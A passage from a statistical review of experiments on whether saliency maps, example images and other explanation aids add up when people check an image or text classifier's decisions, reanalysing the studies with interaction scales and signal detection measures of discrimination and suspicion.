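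*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) shows the same thing with a 100 km car journey. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h. There is therefore a large interaction in travel time but none in speed.

An interaction is removable if some monotonic transformation reduces it to zero. Such a transformation stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others but keeps the scores in the same order. The interaction is removable if each aid helps people whether or not they have the other, but helps less when they do. It is not removable if an aid helps people who lack the other aid and hurts people who have it, because a transformation that preserves order cannot turn a loss into a gain. Loftus called this a crossover interaction. He also pointed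 out that the problem arises even when there is no interaction. If both aids help and their effects add up exactly in percentage points, a different scale will make them sub-additive or super-additive.

Most published interactions are not clear crossovers. Wagenmakers and colleagues looked at the 66 significant 2×2 interactions in one year of a journal on ageing and classed only four as nonremovable. They also showed plots of invented experiments to 100 psychology students and faculty members, and only four of these people recognised a removable interaction as removable.

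On adversarial errors, the estimates from Folke and colleagues do cross over. Examples help people without a map and slightly hurt people with one. If that small loss were real, no scale could make the aids additive, but the loss is well within the noise. Wagenmakers and colleagues classify cases like this, where one factor appears to have no effect at one level of the other, as "borderline nonremovable". They separate these cases from true crossovers because a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

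None of the usual scales comes close to removing the interaction. At the favourable end of its confidence interval, the effect of adding examples to a map is a rise from 49% to about 53%. Without a map, examples take people from 26% to 35%. The effects would be additive only on a scale where these two steps are the same length, but the step without a map is more than twice as long in percentage points and nearly three times as long in log-odds.

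*Buy three but get only two* gives a rule of thumb that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 experiment (the average effect of each factor and their interaction) is always uninterpretable. On adversarial errors, the average effect of examples is 0.195 in log-odds, and having a map or not shifts that effect by 0.265 in either direction. Because the interaction is larger than the average effect of examples, that average should be discounted.

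### Ceilings and floors

Because scores cannot go above 100%, an experimenter can create an interaction by choosing a task that is too easy. If people catch 50% of errors unaided and 80% with either aid, the target for both aids together is 110% when gains are added in percentage points, so every possible result is sub-additive by at least 10 points, however well the aids work together. The independence target is 92% and the log-odds target is 94%, both of which people could reach.

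Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceilings as only the most visible form of the scale problem, since conclusions can also reverse in the middle of the range. Using log-odds does not solve the problem, because although they have no upper limit, they magnify small differences near 100%. This is why the interaction on correct trials looks much bigger on that scale. Small differences are also hard to detect when scores are near a limit, so a test there may miss an aid's effect.

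The ordinary ceiling does not limit scores on the adversarial errors, because all four groups score between 26% and 49% and no target exceeds 60%. But there could be a lower ceiling that nobody has measured. Perhaps no map or set of examples would lead people to expect about half of these errors. The map would then have helped people predict nearly all the errors they could predict, leaving little for the examples to add. The aids would still be redundant for these pictures, but only because of the pictures themselves, and the same two aids might add up on others.

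### Which scale to use

Disciplines disagree about which scale to use. According to Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, psychologists usually read the interaction straight from a logistic regression, as Folke and colleagues did. Economists and sociologists tend to prefer probabilities, and an editorial comment in the *American Sociological Review* declared the case closed against using the regression coefficient. Rohrer and Arslan think the choice should depend on the question. In their simulated data on 10,000 employees, some workers get mentoring meant to stop them from quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The drop in probability is larger on site (13.9 points against 3.4), but the drop in log-odds is larger among remote workers (1.46 against 0.59). A company that can't afford to mentor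 everyone and wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site workers, since that prevents more resignations.

Results on a single scale aren't enough to support a claim about mechanism. "The map and the examples give people the same information" is a claim about what happens in people's heads, but percentages measure only the decisions they make. Loftus showed that when extra understanding brings smaller and smaller gains in accuracy, the effects that can't be interpreted are those that shrink towards the top of the scale, as sub-additive benefits do. Foucquier and Guedj describe a related problem, in which a pharmacologist divides one drug between two tubes and tests them as if they were different drugs. In their example, a dose of 4 has a 25% effect and a dose of 8 has a 91% effect. Adding the effects of two doses of 4 predicts 50%, and assuming independence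 predicts about 44%. The actual effect of 91% exceeds both, so by either standard the drug is synergistic with itself.

The opposite could easily happen with examples. If two photographs help a lot and the next two help less, an experimenter who treated each pair as a separate aid would find the pairs sub-additive, although all four photographs do the same job. Pharmacologists can guard against this by measuring each drug at several doses and comparing the amounts needed for the same effect, an approach called Loewe additivity. The number of example photographs could serve as a dose, but a dose is harder to define for a saliency map.

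Percentage points are the right unit for deciding what to put on an overseer's screen, because a missed error does the same harm whether people catch few errors or most of them. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to conclusions in percentage points, since these concern only the observed scores. A developer who already provides one aid needs to know only what the second would add. In the invented case with 84.5%, the second aid cuts missed errors from 30 in 100 to 15.5, which may well be worthwhile even though the aids are sub-additive in percentage points.

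Other scales are useful to the developer when the overseers differ from the people in the experiment. Suppose an aid raised the share of errors caught from 50% to 70% in the experiment, and the developer wants to give it to specialists who already catch 90%. Adding 20 points would give 110%, which is impossible. If the aid helps people catch 40% of the errors they would otherwise miss, the specialists will catch 94%. If it multiplies the odds of catching an error by 2.33, they will catch 95.5%. The developer can't tell from the experiment alone which of these to expect.

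## Do the aids reveal errors or only make people more suspicious?

People can predict more of an AI's errors just by expecting errors more often, even if they understand the AI no better. Someone who expects an error every time scores 100% on trials where the AI errs and 0% on trials where it is correct. The benchmarks for additivity apply to one type of trial at a time, so extra suspicion counts as a benefit on error trials. To separate suspicion from insight, we have to consider both types together.

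### Two measures instead of one

Signal detection theory describes how people decide between two possibilities when the evidence is unreliable. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study human oversight, distinguishing how well people detect an AI's errors from how readily they report an error. The oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong.

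The theory uses two numbers from each group of participants. The hit rate, H, is the share of error trials on which people expect an error. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct trials on which they expect one. In the prediction task, H is accuracy on error trials, and F is 100% minus accuracy on correct trials.

Suppose each picture gives a person some impression of how likely the AI is to be wrong. The impression is stronger on error trials on average, but it varies, so some correct trials look more suspicious than some error trials. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions on each type of trial follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The person picks a cut-off and expects an error whenever the impression exceeds it. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance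 of the cut-off from the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling errors from correct decisions. A lower c means they are more suspicious, in that they need less evidence before they expect an error.

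In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. d′ is about 2 for both, and they differ only in the criterion, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second. The first person's memory still seems better if accuracy is averaged over old and new faces, because the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%.

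The criterion matters in Folke and colleagues' task. Participants saw one picture with two possible labels, and had to decide how odd a picture must be before they would choose the less obvious label. Folke and colleagues call this a "two alternative forced choice", and Wixted notes that such tasks need no criterion, but he means tasks that show both items at once, so that a person can pick the stronger one.

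### What the map and the examples changed

Folke and colleagues don't report d′ or c, but anyone can calculate them from the published regression coefficients. For people without aids, H is 25.7% on adversarial errors and F is 2.7%, so z(H) is −0.65, z(F) is −1.92, d′ is 1.27 and c is 1.29. The last column of the table adds the separate effects of the two aids on d′ and on c and converts the result back into percentages.

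| Adversarial errors and correct trials | No aid | Map | Examples | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% | 60% |
| False alarms | 3% | 5% | 12% | 12% | 19% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.27 | 1.58 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Criterion, c | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The high criterion without aids fits belief projection, because people who project their own beliefs onto the AI need a lot of evidence before they expect it to make a mistake.

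The map made people better at telling errors from correct answers, and also more suspicious. Most of the increase in the share of errors they predicted came from suspicion. If the map had lowered the criterion to 0.82 and left d′ at 1.27, people would have predicted about 43% of the errors. Suspicion therefore accounts for 17 of the 23 percentage points the map added, and better discrimination for the other 6.

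The examples raised hits by 10 points and false alarms by 9. They made people about as suspicious as the map did, but worse at telling errors from correct decisions, with d′ falling from 1.27 to 0.82. The examples had seemed to help a little when only error trials were counted.

With both aids, d′ is 1.09, very close to the additive prediction of 1.13, but the criterion (c) is 0.62, well above the prediction of 0.32. People predicted 47% of the errors, compared with 60% under full additivity. If c had been 0.32 and d′ still 1.09, they would have predicted 59%, so the criterion accounts for almost all of the sub-additivity on error trials. Each aid made people more suspicious, but the two together increased suspicion by less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because there is a limit to how suspicious people will become.

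The two aids have additive effects on discrimination, but the effects have opposite signs. The map raises discrimination by 0.31 and the examples lower it by 0.45, so people with both aids tell the AI's errors from its correct decisions slightly less well than people with neither. Their higher hit rate comes entirely from greater suspicion. The overlap on error trials is therefore poor evidence that the map and the examples give people the same information about the AI's mistakes. On these estimates, the examples gave people no useful information about where the mistakes were.

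The larger experiment by Yang and colleagues shows even less evidence of better discrimination. People with maps and helpful examples had only a slightly higher d′ than people without aids (about 0.65 versus 0.60), while their c was lower (0.48 versus 0.75). An aid that only made people more suspicious would raise accuracy when the AI was wrong and lower it when the AI was right, by the same amount in log-odds. The coefficients for maps, +0.43 and −0.56, fit that pattern at least as well as they fit Yang and colleagues' conclusion that maps expose the AI's errors.

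### How firm are these estimates?

Like the percentages behind them, these values of d′ and c describe a typical participant and are not averages over people. They also depend on very few false alarms. With 40 people per group and 30 correct trials each, a rate of 2.7% means about 33 false alarms in 1,200 answers. At that rate, a participant would have a 44% chance of making none, and z is undefined for a rate of zero. Wixted recommends replacing a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of trials, which here would be 0.5/30, or 1.7%.

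Nobody has published standard errors for these values. A rough calculation from the regression's standard errors and the number of trials gives a standard error of about 0.2 for the interaction in d′. The estimate is −0.04, so the true value could plausibly be between −0.4 and +0.3. Discrimination looks additive, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable departure from additivity. The interaction in the criterion is clearer, at +0.30 with a standard error of roughly 0.07. Both standard errors are probably underestimates.

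Some participants may also have noticed that a photograph was unusual without understanding anything about the AI, because none of the correct trials used adversarial photographs. Using the ordinary errors instead avoids this problem and gives much the same pattern. With both aids, d′ is 0.89 against an additive prediction of 0.86, and c is 0.73 against 0.45. This is only a partial check, since it uses the same false alarms. The map's gain in d′ also shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13, which makes it look less useful.

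Wixted warns that real data often violate the assumption of equally wide curves. If the impressions vary more on error trials, a change in the criterion can alter d′ even when people discriminate equally well. The comparison between the two aids does not depend on this assumption, because people with the map had more hits and fewer false alarms than people with examples, and a shift in the criterion cannot produce both. The additive prediction for d′ is less secure, but a similar calculation in log-odds also gives a small interaction in discrimination (+0.12) and a large one in the criterion.

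An experimenter can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking people how confident they are. Confidence ratings show how hits and false alarms would change together under stricter and looser criteria. The resulting curve, called the receiver operating characteristic, gives a measure of discrimination that doesn't assume the bell curves are equally wide.

### Criterion shifts in other studies

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift in 290 people who had to judge whether a theme was present among 16 words. Some received recommendations prepared with GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no AI help, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Neither significantly changed d′ or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the subject discriminated better, but their criterion was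 no different.

In that study, a hit means spotting a theme that is really there, so the lower criterion means people were readier to see themes, not more suspicious of the AI. With 20 trials per person, the study could also have missed modest changes in d′. It still shows that explanations can change people's decisions considerably while barely changing an overall accuracy score.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) reanalysed four datasets with 16 conditions in which people saw an explanation, including highlighted words and examples. They had expected explanations to make people better at discriminating between right and wrong advice and more willing to take advice, but found no clear pattern in either. Discrimination was weak even in the ten datasets without explanations. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right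 and 20% if it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.43.

These values of d′ also depend on how obvious the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, for a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors of two points and 55% of errors of four points. At the same false-alarm rate, d′ would range from 0.7 to 1.4 with no change in what the experts were shown. Comparing d′ between experiments is therefore a poor way to judge the aids unless the errors are equally hard to spot.

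Extra material can also make an automated overseer raise more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations that came with shorter or longer accounts of how another AI had supposedly verified them. The models caught over 99% of the errors whatever the length of the account, because the evidence against a wrong recommendation was always visible. But in the most susceptible model, longer accounts raised the false alarm rate from 58% to 96%. Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed. People may not behave like any of these models, but the result shows that a test with only wrong recommendations could miss the whole effect of an aid.

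Müller reports a pattern across studies of saliency maps that may have a similar cause. The maps usually helped people predict the AI's behaviour only where the AI was wrong, but usually helped people judge the image with the AI's help only where the AI was right. Extra suspicion would help only on the AI's errors, and extra trust only on its correct answers, even if people got no better at telling the two apart.

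### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong on two thirds of the pictures in Folke and colleagues' experiment, so participants who suspected an error would usually have been right. In ordinary use, most decisions are correct, so there are many more opportunities for false alarms. The next table applies the estimated rates to 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and treats every error as adversarial.

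| | No aid | Map | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors predicted, out of 100 | 26 | 49 | 35 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 24 | 48 | 104 | 109 |
| Accuracy with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| Accuracy with two thirds errors | 50% | 64% | 53% | 61% |

When only 10% of decisions are wrong, the map's 14-point advantage in overall accuracy disappears, and the examples lower accuracy by 7 points. People without aids score 90%, which is also what someone who never raised an alarm would score. About half of the alarms are justified when people have no aid or the map, compared with a quarter when they have examples.

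The point at which an aid stops improving accuracy follows from a short calculation. If a share e of the AI's decisions are wrong, overall accuracy is eH + (1 − e)(1 − F). An aid that raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false-alarm rate by ΔF therefore changes accuracy by eΔH − (1 − e)ΔF. Setting this to zero gives the break-even error rate:

$$e^* = \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta H + \Delta F}$$

For the map, ΔH is 23.0 points and ΔF is 2.6, so the break-even error rate, e*, is about 10%. It is 48% for examples and 31% for both aids together. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it is 36% for maps with helpful examples. Few organisations would use a classifier with an error rate as high as these last three.

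The calculation assumes that people's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same when errors become rarer. People might instead become less suspicious if they notice that the AI is usually right, but they can be slow to notice how often an AI fails. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students an AI that classified heart sounds. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Only 12.5% of the participants mentioned a decline when asked about the experiment in general, and 37.5% reported one when asked directly. People who miss a decline this large may not adapt to a difference between 10% and 5% errors either.

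### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which is seldom true. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives the example of pill dispensing, where a false alarm causes a minor disruption and a miss can lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. If a missed error costs k times as much as a false alarm, the break-even rate becomes

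$$e^* = \frac{\Delta F}{k\,\Delta H + \Delta F}$$

With k = 10, the map is better than no aid once about 1% of decisions are wrong, both aids together once about 4% are wrong, and examples alone once about 8% are wrong. For someone who already has the map, adding examples is not worthwhile at any value of k if the estimates are exactly right. Even at the favourable end of the uncertainty, where examples raise hits by 4 points and false alarms by 7, a miss would have to be at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm to justify adding them when 10% of decisions are wrong.

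Costs also determine how suspicious an overseer should be. With equally wide bell curves, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-e}{k\,e}$$

People without aids have a d′ of 1.27. Their best criterion is −0.54 in an experiment where two thirds of the AI's decisions are wrong and misses are as bad as false alarms. If only 10% are wrong, the best criterion is 1.73, so their actual criterion of 1.29 is already slightly too suspicious. But if a miss is also ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion drops to about −0.1, and people are far too trusting. The same shift in criterion can therefore improve decisions in one workplace and worsen them in another.

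Participants in online experiments may not have such consequences in mind. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that the non-experts in its simulated medical task may have treated both kinds of mistake as equally serious, though physicians usually don't. It proposes giving the two mistakes different penalties or incentives in the experiment.

Where more suspicion is useful, an aid may not be the simplest way to produce it. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives can also move the criterion. Suppose an instruction lowered the criterion of people without aids to 0.62, matching people who had both the map and the examples, and left their d′ at 1.27. They would then predict 51% of adversarial errors with 10% false alarms, slightly better than the 47% and 12% of people with both aids. An instruction would do worse than the map alone. If it matched the map's criterion of 0.82,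 it would produce 43% hits and 7% false alarms, compared with 49% and 5% for people who saw the map.

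## What happens when people see the AI's answer and must accept or reject it?

Folke and colleagues' participants had to guess the AI's answer, but an overseer can see it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) is the closest equivalent for people who see the answer. In that study, 274 people named birds in photographs, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answers. Some people saw a map with the suggestion, some saw examples, some saw both and some saw neither. When the AI was wrong, people with both aids were the most likely to give up a correct answer.

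### The bird experiment

Each participant viewed 12 photographs of birds and had a reference picture of every species. For each one, they named the bird, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 birds (58%), which Casolin and colleagues chose to match the accuracy of people in their pilot studies. The researchers told participants that the AI was about as accurate as an average person, and did not reveal anyone's score until the end.

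The maps came from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's fair share of a team's winnings, calculated as the average amount the team gains when that player joins, across every possible joining order. SHAP treats the pixels as the players and the classifier's score as the winnings. There are too many orders to try, so the version used here estimates the values from the network's gradients.

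The examples were the two training photographs closest to the bird by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of activity in a late layer of the network and ignores its overall strength. Casolin and colleagues left out the species names because they would have given people information that a map doesn't contain. The photographs are therefore not quite labelled examples, although people could compare them with the labelled reference pictures.

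Casolin and colleagues gave the group with both aids SHAP maps drawn on the two neighbours. By this description, that group saw maps of the example photographs but not the map of the bird itself, which the map-only group saw. Casolin and colleagues argue that the difference is small because the maps of the neighbours highlighted much the same features as the map of the bird. They wanted all three kinds of explanation to carry roughly equal information. If they succeeded, the second aid mostly repeated the first, so the effects would probably overlap.

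### Two measures of reliance

A person can go wrong by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. Casolin and colleagues measure the two separately, as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{all wrong first answers where the AI was correct}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer}}{\text{all correct first answers where the AI was wrong}}$$

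Suppose someone's first answer is wrong on three birds that the AI gets right, and they switch to the AI's answer for one of them. Their AI reliance is 33%. If their first answer is right on three birds that the AI gets wrong, and they keep it for two of them, their self-reliance is 67%. Higher is better on both measures.

Self-reliance covers only the AI errors where people had already found the right answer, which should be the easiest to resist, so it differs from the share of all errors that people catch. A person who swaps their own wrong species for the AI's wrong species doesn't affect either measure.

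Casolin and colleagues calculated both measures for each participant and then averaged them. Pooling all the answers would give more weight to people who make more mistakes. For example, if one person gives one wrong answer and ignores correct advice to change it, and another gives two and follows correct advice both times, the pooled AI reliance is 67% but the average of the two people is 50%.

However, each person's score depends on very few trials. First answers were right about 59% of the time, which leaves roughly three relevant trials per person for each measure. Some people may have had none, which would leave their score undefined, and Casolin and colleagues set undefined scores to 50%. That could distort a comparison between groups. If 5% of a group had undefined self-reliance scores and the rest averaged 90%, the group's average would drop to 88%.

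### What the aids changed

| | No explanation | Map | Examples | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% | 74.2% |
| AI reliance | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 41.0% |
| Gain from first to final accuracy, in points | 7.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

The last column adds the effects in percentage points. Casolin and colleagues did not calculate it or test for an interaction. They treated the four groups as separate conditions and compared groups with examples to groups without them.

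Those comparisons show a trade-off. People who saw examples, with or without maps, had higher AI reliance than people who saw only maps, by between 0.3 and 32.9 points (99% confidence interval). But their self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 points lower than that of people who got no explanation (95% interval). So people who saw examples switched more often both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

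Signal detection measures give a similar picture if a switch to correct advice counts as a hit and giving up a correct answer counts as a false alarm. Calculated from the published averages, d′, which measures how well people separated good advice from bad, is 0.99 without explanations, 0.55 with maps, 0.79 with examples and 0.61 with both. The criterion, which is higher when people are more reluctant to switch, is 0.72, 0.71, 0.42 and 0.30 respectively. These figures are rough because the two kinds of trial used different birds and each d′ has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.20. They suggest that examples mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, with no sign that any explanation helped people tell good advice from bad.

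Almost none of this shows up in final accuracy, which was 66.9% without explanations and 63.4% with both aids, a difference that could easily be chance. All four groups ended up more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI alone. When Casolin and colleagues split people by ability, they found weak evidence that only the more able people without explanations beat both.

### Did the losses add up?

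The map lowered self-reliance by 5.1 points and the examples lowered it by 9.5. If these losses were additive, people with both aids would score 74.2%. They scored 72.7%, so the interaction is −1.5 points, which is very close to additive. The choice of scale hardly matters here, since the expected score would be 74.7% if each aid independently removed its own share of correct answers and 71.3% if the effects added in log-odds.

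However, the estimate is too imprecise to establish additivity. Casolin and colleagues don't list their group sizes, but their test statistics imply between 65 and 71 people per group. With the published standard deviations, those sizes give the interaction a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% confidence interval from −15 to +12. If the harms overlapped completely, a map would do no further damage to people who already had examples. People with both aids would then score 79.3%, the same as people with examples alone, and the interaction would be +5.1, which is well inside the interval. The experiment therefore can't show whether the losses add up or fully overlap.

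The effects on AI reliance look less additive. The map lowered reliance by 8.0 points and the examples raised it by 7.9, so if the effects were additive, the two together would have had almost no effect. But reliance was 9.3 points higher among people with both aids than among people with neither. The interaction is +9.4 points with a standard error of about 8, so the true value could plausibly be from −6 to +25. If the interaction is real, the examples cancelled the map's tendency to reduce reliance. The interaction could also have arisen because people with both aids saw maps on different photographs.

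Casolin and colleagues conclude that the combination is "no more beneficial or detrimental" for reliance than the explanations it contains. This conclusion is about whether people with both aids differ from people with one, not whether the aids' effects add up. If both aids do harm and the harms add up, the combination must be worse than either aid alone. Estimated self-reliance was indeed lower with the combination, by 6.6 points compared with examples alone and 11.0 points compared with the map alone. Neither difference was significant, but the interval for the comparison with examples runs from a 17-point loss to a 4-point gain. Showing that the combination is no worse would require an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Casolin and colleagues suggest that the combination may have overloaded people with information.

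### Better at predicting errors, worse at resisting them

The same participants then used the explanations to predict the AI's answers for four new birds. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had chosen, people with examples predicted its answer 33.6 points more accurately than people with only a map (give or take 21 points). In the first part of the experiment, almost all the explanations were of this high quality, and people with examples were more likely to switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

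Buçinca and colleagues found that results from a prediction task may not carry over to decisions, and in this experiment the same people's results differed between the two tasks. Leakage probably explains much of the difference. As Casolin and colleagues acknowledge, someone who recognises the species in the neighbouring photographs can work out the AI's answer without knowing why the AI chose it.

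The 33.6-point prediction result is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, though, because it comes from only four photographs, one for each combination of right or wrong AI and good or poor explanation. One unusual bird could have changed the result. The comparison also merges people who saw only examples with people who saw both examples and maps, so it doesn't show whether the maps added anything.

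### Maps and neighbours tested separately

In the yes-or-no task that Nguyen and colleagues used, the best aid depended on the pictures:

| Correct yes-or-no decisions | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

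Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's score. Neighbours helped with everyday pictures, where people could see that a bee-eater lacks the colours of a lorikeet. With dogs, the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the correct one, so they made a wrong label look right.

The results depend heavily on the mix of trials. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary dog photographs by weighting each kind of trial by how often it occurs in the original collection. On this estimate, people shown neighbours did best, at 82.9%. A simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score reached 81.1%, and people with only the score or a heatmap did worse than the rule.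 Nguyen and colleagues report that people with explanations generally accepted more labels, which helps when most labels are right but hurts when most are wrong. The estimate also leaves out the adversarial dogs, which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, and this accounts for part of the change.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested combining maps and neighbours in future work, but none of their groups saw both. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM added 0.1 points and neighbours added 3.6. If these effects are additive, people who see both should score 76.2%, practically the same as with neighbours alone. For the dog images, additivity predicts that Extremal Perturbation and neighbours would together lower the score to about 52%.

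### Why the task changes when maps help

Maps tend to help people predict the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, and classify images when it is right. Müller attributes this difference to what people need from a map in each task. People predicting the AI's answer need to notice that it is relying on the wrong features, while people classifying an image need to find the features that matter, and a map highlights those only if the AI relied on them.

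There is fairly little evidence for the second half of the pattern. In one medical study, maps helped doctors find a disease that was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. Müller's other examples concern people learning to tell similar categories apart, and she elsewhere counts two of those studies as prediction tasks. Casolin and colleagues' results don't fit the pattern well either, since people with maps scored slightly lower than people without explanations on both measures of reliance, though both differences could be due to chance.

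A reversal could also occur if an aid draws people towards the AI's label. Such an aid helps people predict the AI's errors, because the wrong label is then the correct prediction, but it makes them accept errors when they are judging the label. This would explain why examples looked helpful on error trials in Folke and colleagues' experiment and harmful in Casolin and colleagues'. It can't be the full explanation, because Folke and colleagues' examples also made people worse at predicting the AI's correct answers.

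Müller's review does contain some encouraging results for combinations. In all six studies that added information about what the AI had recognised to a map of the image areas it relied on, the combination worked better than the map alone. Two of the six added similar pictures from the training data. But Müller included combinations only if researchers had compared them with a plain map, and that comparison doesn't show whether the map was still useful once people had the other information. It may not have been, since maps usually did worse than examples and other kinds of explanation in direct comparisons. Most of the six studies also used tasks about the AI's behaviour rather than decisions about images.

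### Combinations in medicine and recent image studies

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested all four conditions with 85 doctors and medical students, but the second aid was a written explanation rather than worked examples. For each chest X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Every participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. The AI was right 70% of the time. To keep experience with one kind of explanation from affecting the next, Kayser and colleagues told participants that each set came from a different AI.

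The written explanations made people rely too much on the AI, and adding a map reduced this over-reliance. Kayser and colleagues call the two aids complementary and the combination the most useful of the three options. As in Yang and colleagues' paper, "complementary" doesn't imply an interaction, because the map might have reduced over-reliance just as much without the text.

The effect of an explanation also depended on whether it was medically accurate, which three radiologists rated separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. Accurate explanations helped when the suggestion was right, but misled people into agreeing when it was wrong. The AI might, for example, describe real features of an X-ray but attach them to the wrong diagnosis. Inaccurate explanations of wrong suggestions helped people spot the error. A test of two aids could therefore show different interactions for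 accurate and inaccurate explanations, even with the same people and the same AI.

No image or medical experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared groups that saw maps, examples, both or neither. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) used the same four-group design, but its two explanations were a list of facial movements and a picture marking them, so it paired a picture with text, as the X-ray experiment did. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) gave 24 people heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for bird images, but as separate types of explanation.

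Recent medical experiments have usually compared single formats or complete packages. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a package of saliency maps and scores for regions of the face had little effect on diagnosis overall. Because the experiment tested only the full package, it could not show whether one format helped while the other did harm. The 101 radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* saw a plain diagnosis, a list of alternatives or a chain of reasoning, but never a combination of these formats.

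Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians and found that direct comparisons between types of explanation are still rare. They describe one study of 28 clinicians in which progressively more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version. In another, of 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Both studies suggest that more explanation may not help, but neither shows what the added material would have done without the maps.

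Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about examples than Casolin and colleagues' results suggest. In two small studies, with 10 and 16 clinicians, explanations based on examples or contrasts improved accuracy without encouraging people to follow the AI blindly. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other used similar cases to prompt people to compare for themselves. Casolin and colleagues' neighbours nearly always supported the AI's answer. Examples chosen to challenge the AI might raise self-reliance instead of lowering it, and could then interact quite differently with a map.

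## Do aids add up when people check text and the answers of language models?

The closest text version of the experiments with maps and examples is a trivia game. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave quiz players highlighted words, related training texts and a computer's guesses, in every combination. Highlights and training texts seemed to be super-additive for expert players, the opposite of what Folke and colleagues found with images, but the estimate is very rough. Later experiments used language models and mostly showed people evidence about a claim instead of examples of how the model classifies. Few included the groups needed to calculate an interaction.

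### A quiz with three aids

In Quizbowl, players hear or read a question one word at a time, with the hard clues first and the easy ones last. A player can interrupt ("buzz") to answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. In Feng and Boyd-Graber's version, each player had a computer teammate that updated its guesses every four words, and the player decided when to trust it.

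The computer searched Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions for the text that best matched the words so far, and gave that text's label as its answer. This simple method yields three aids:

- Guesses are the computer's ten best answers, with a score for each.
- Evidence consists of snippets from the training texts that best match the question.
- Highlights mark the words in the question that produced the match.

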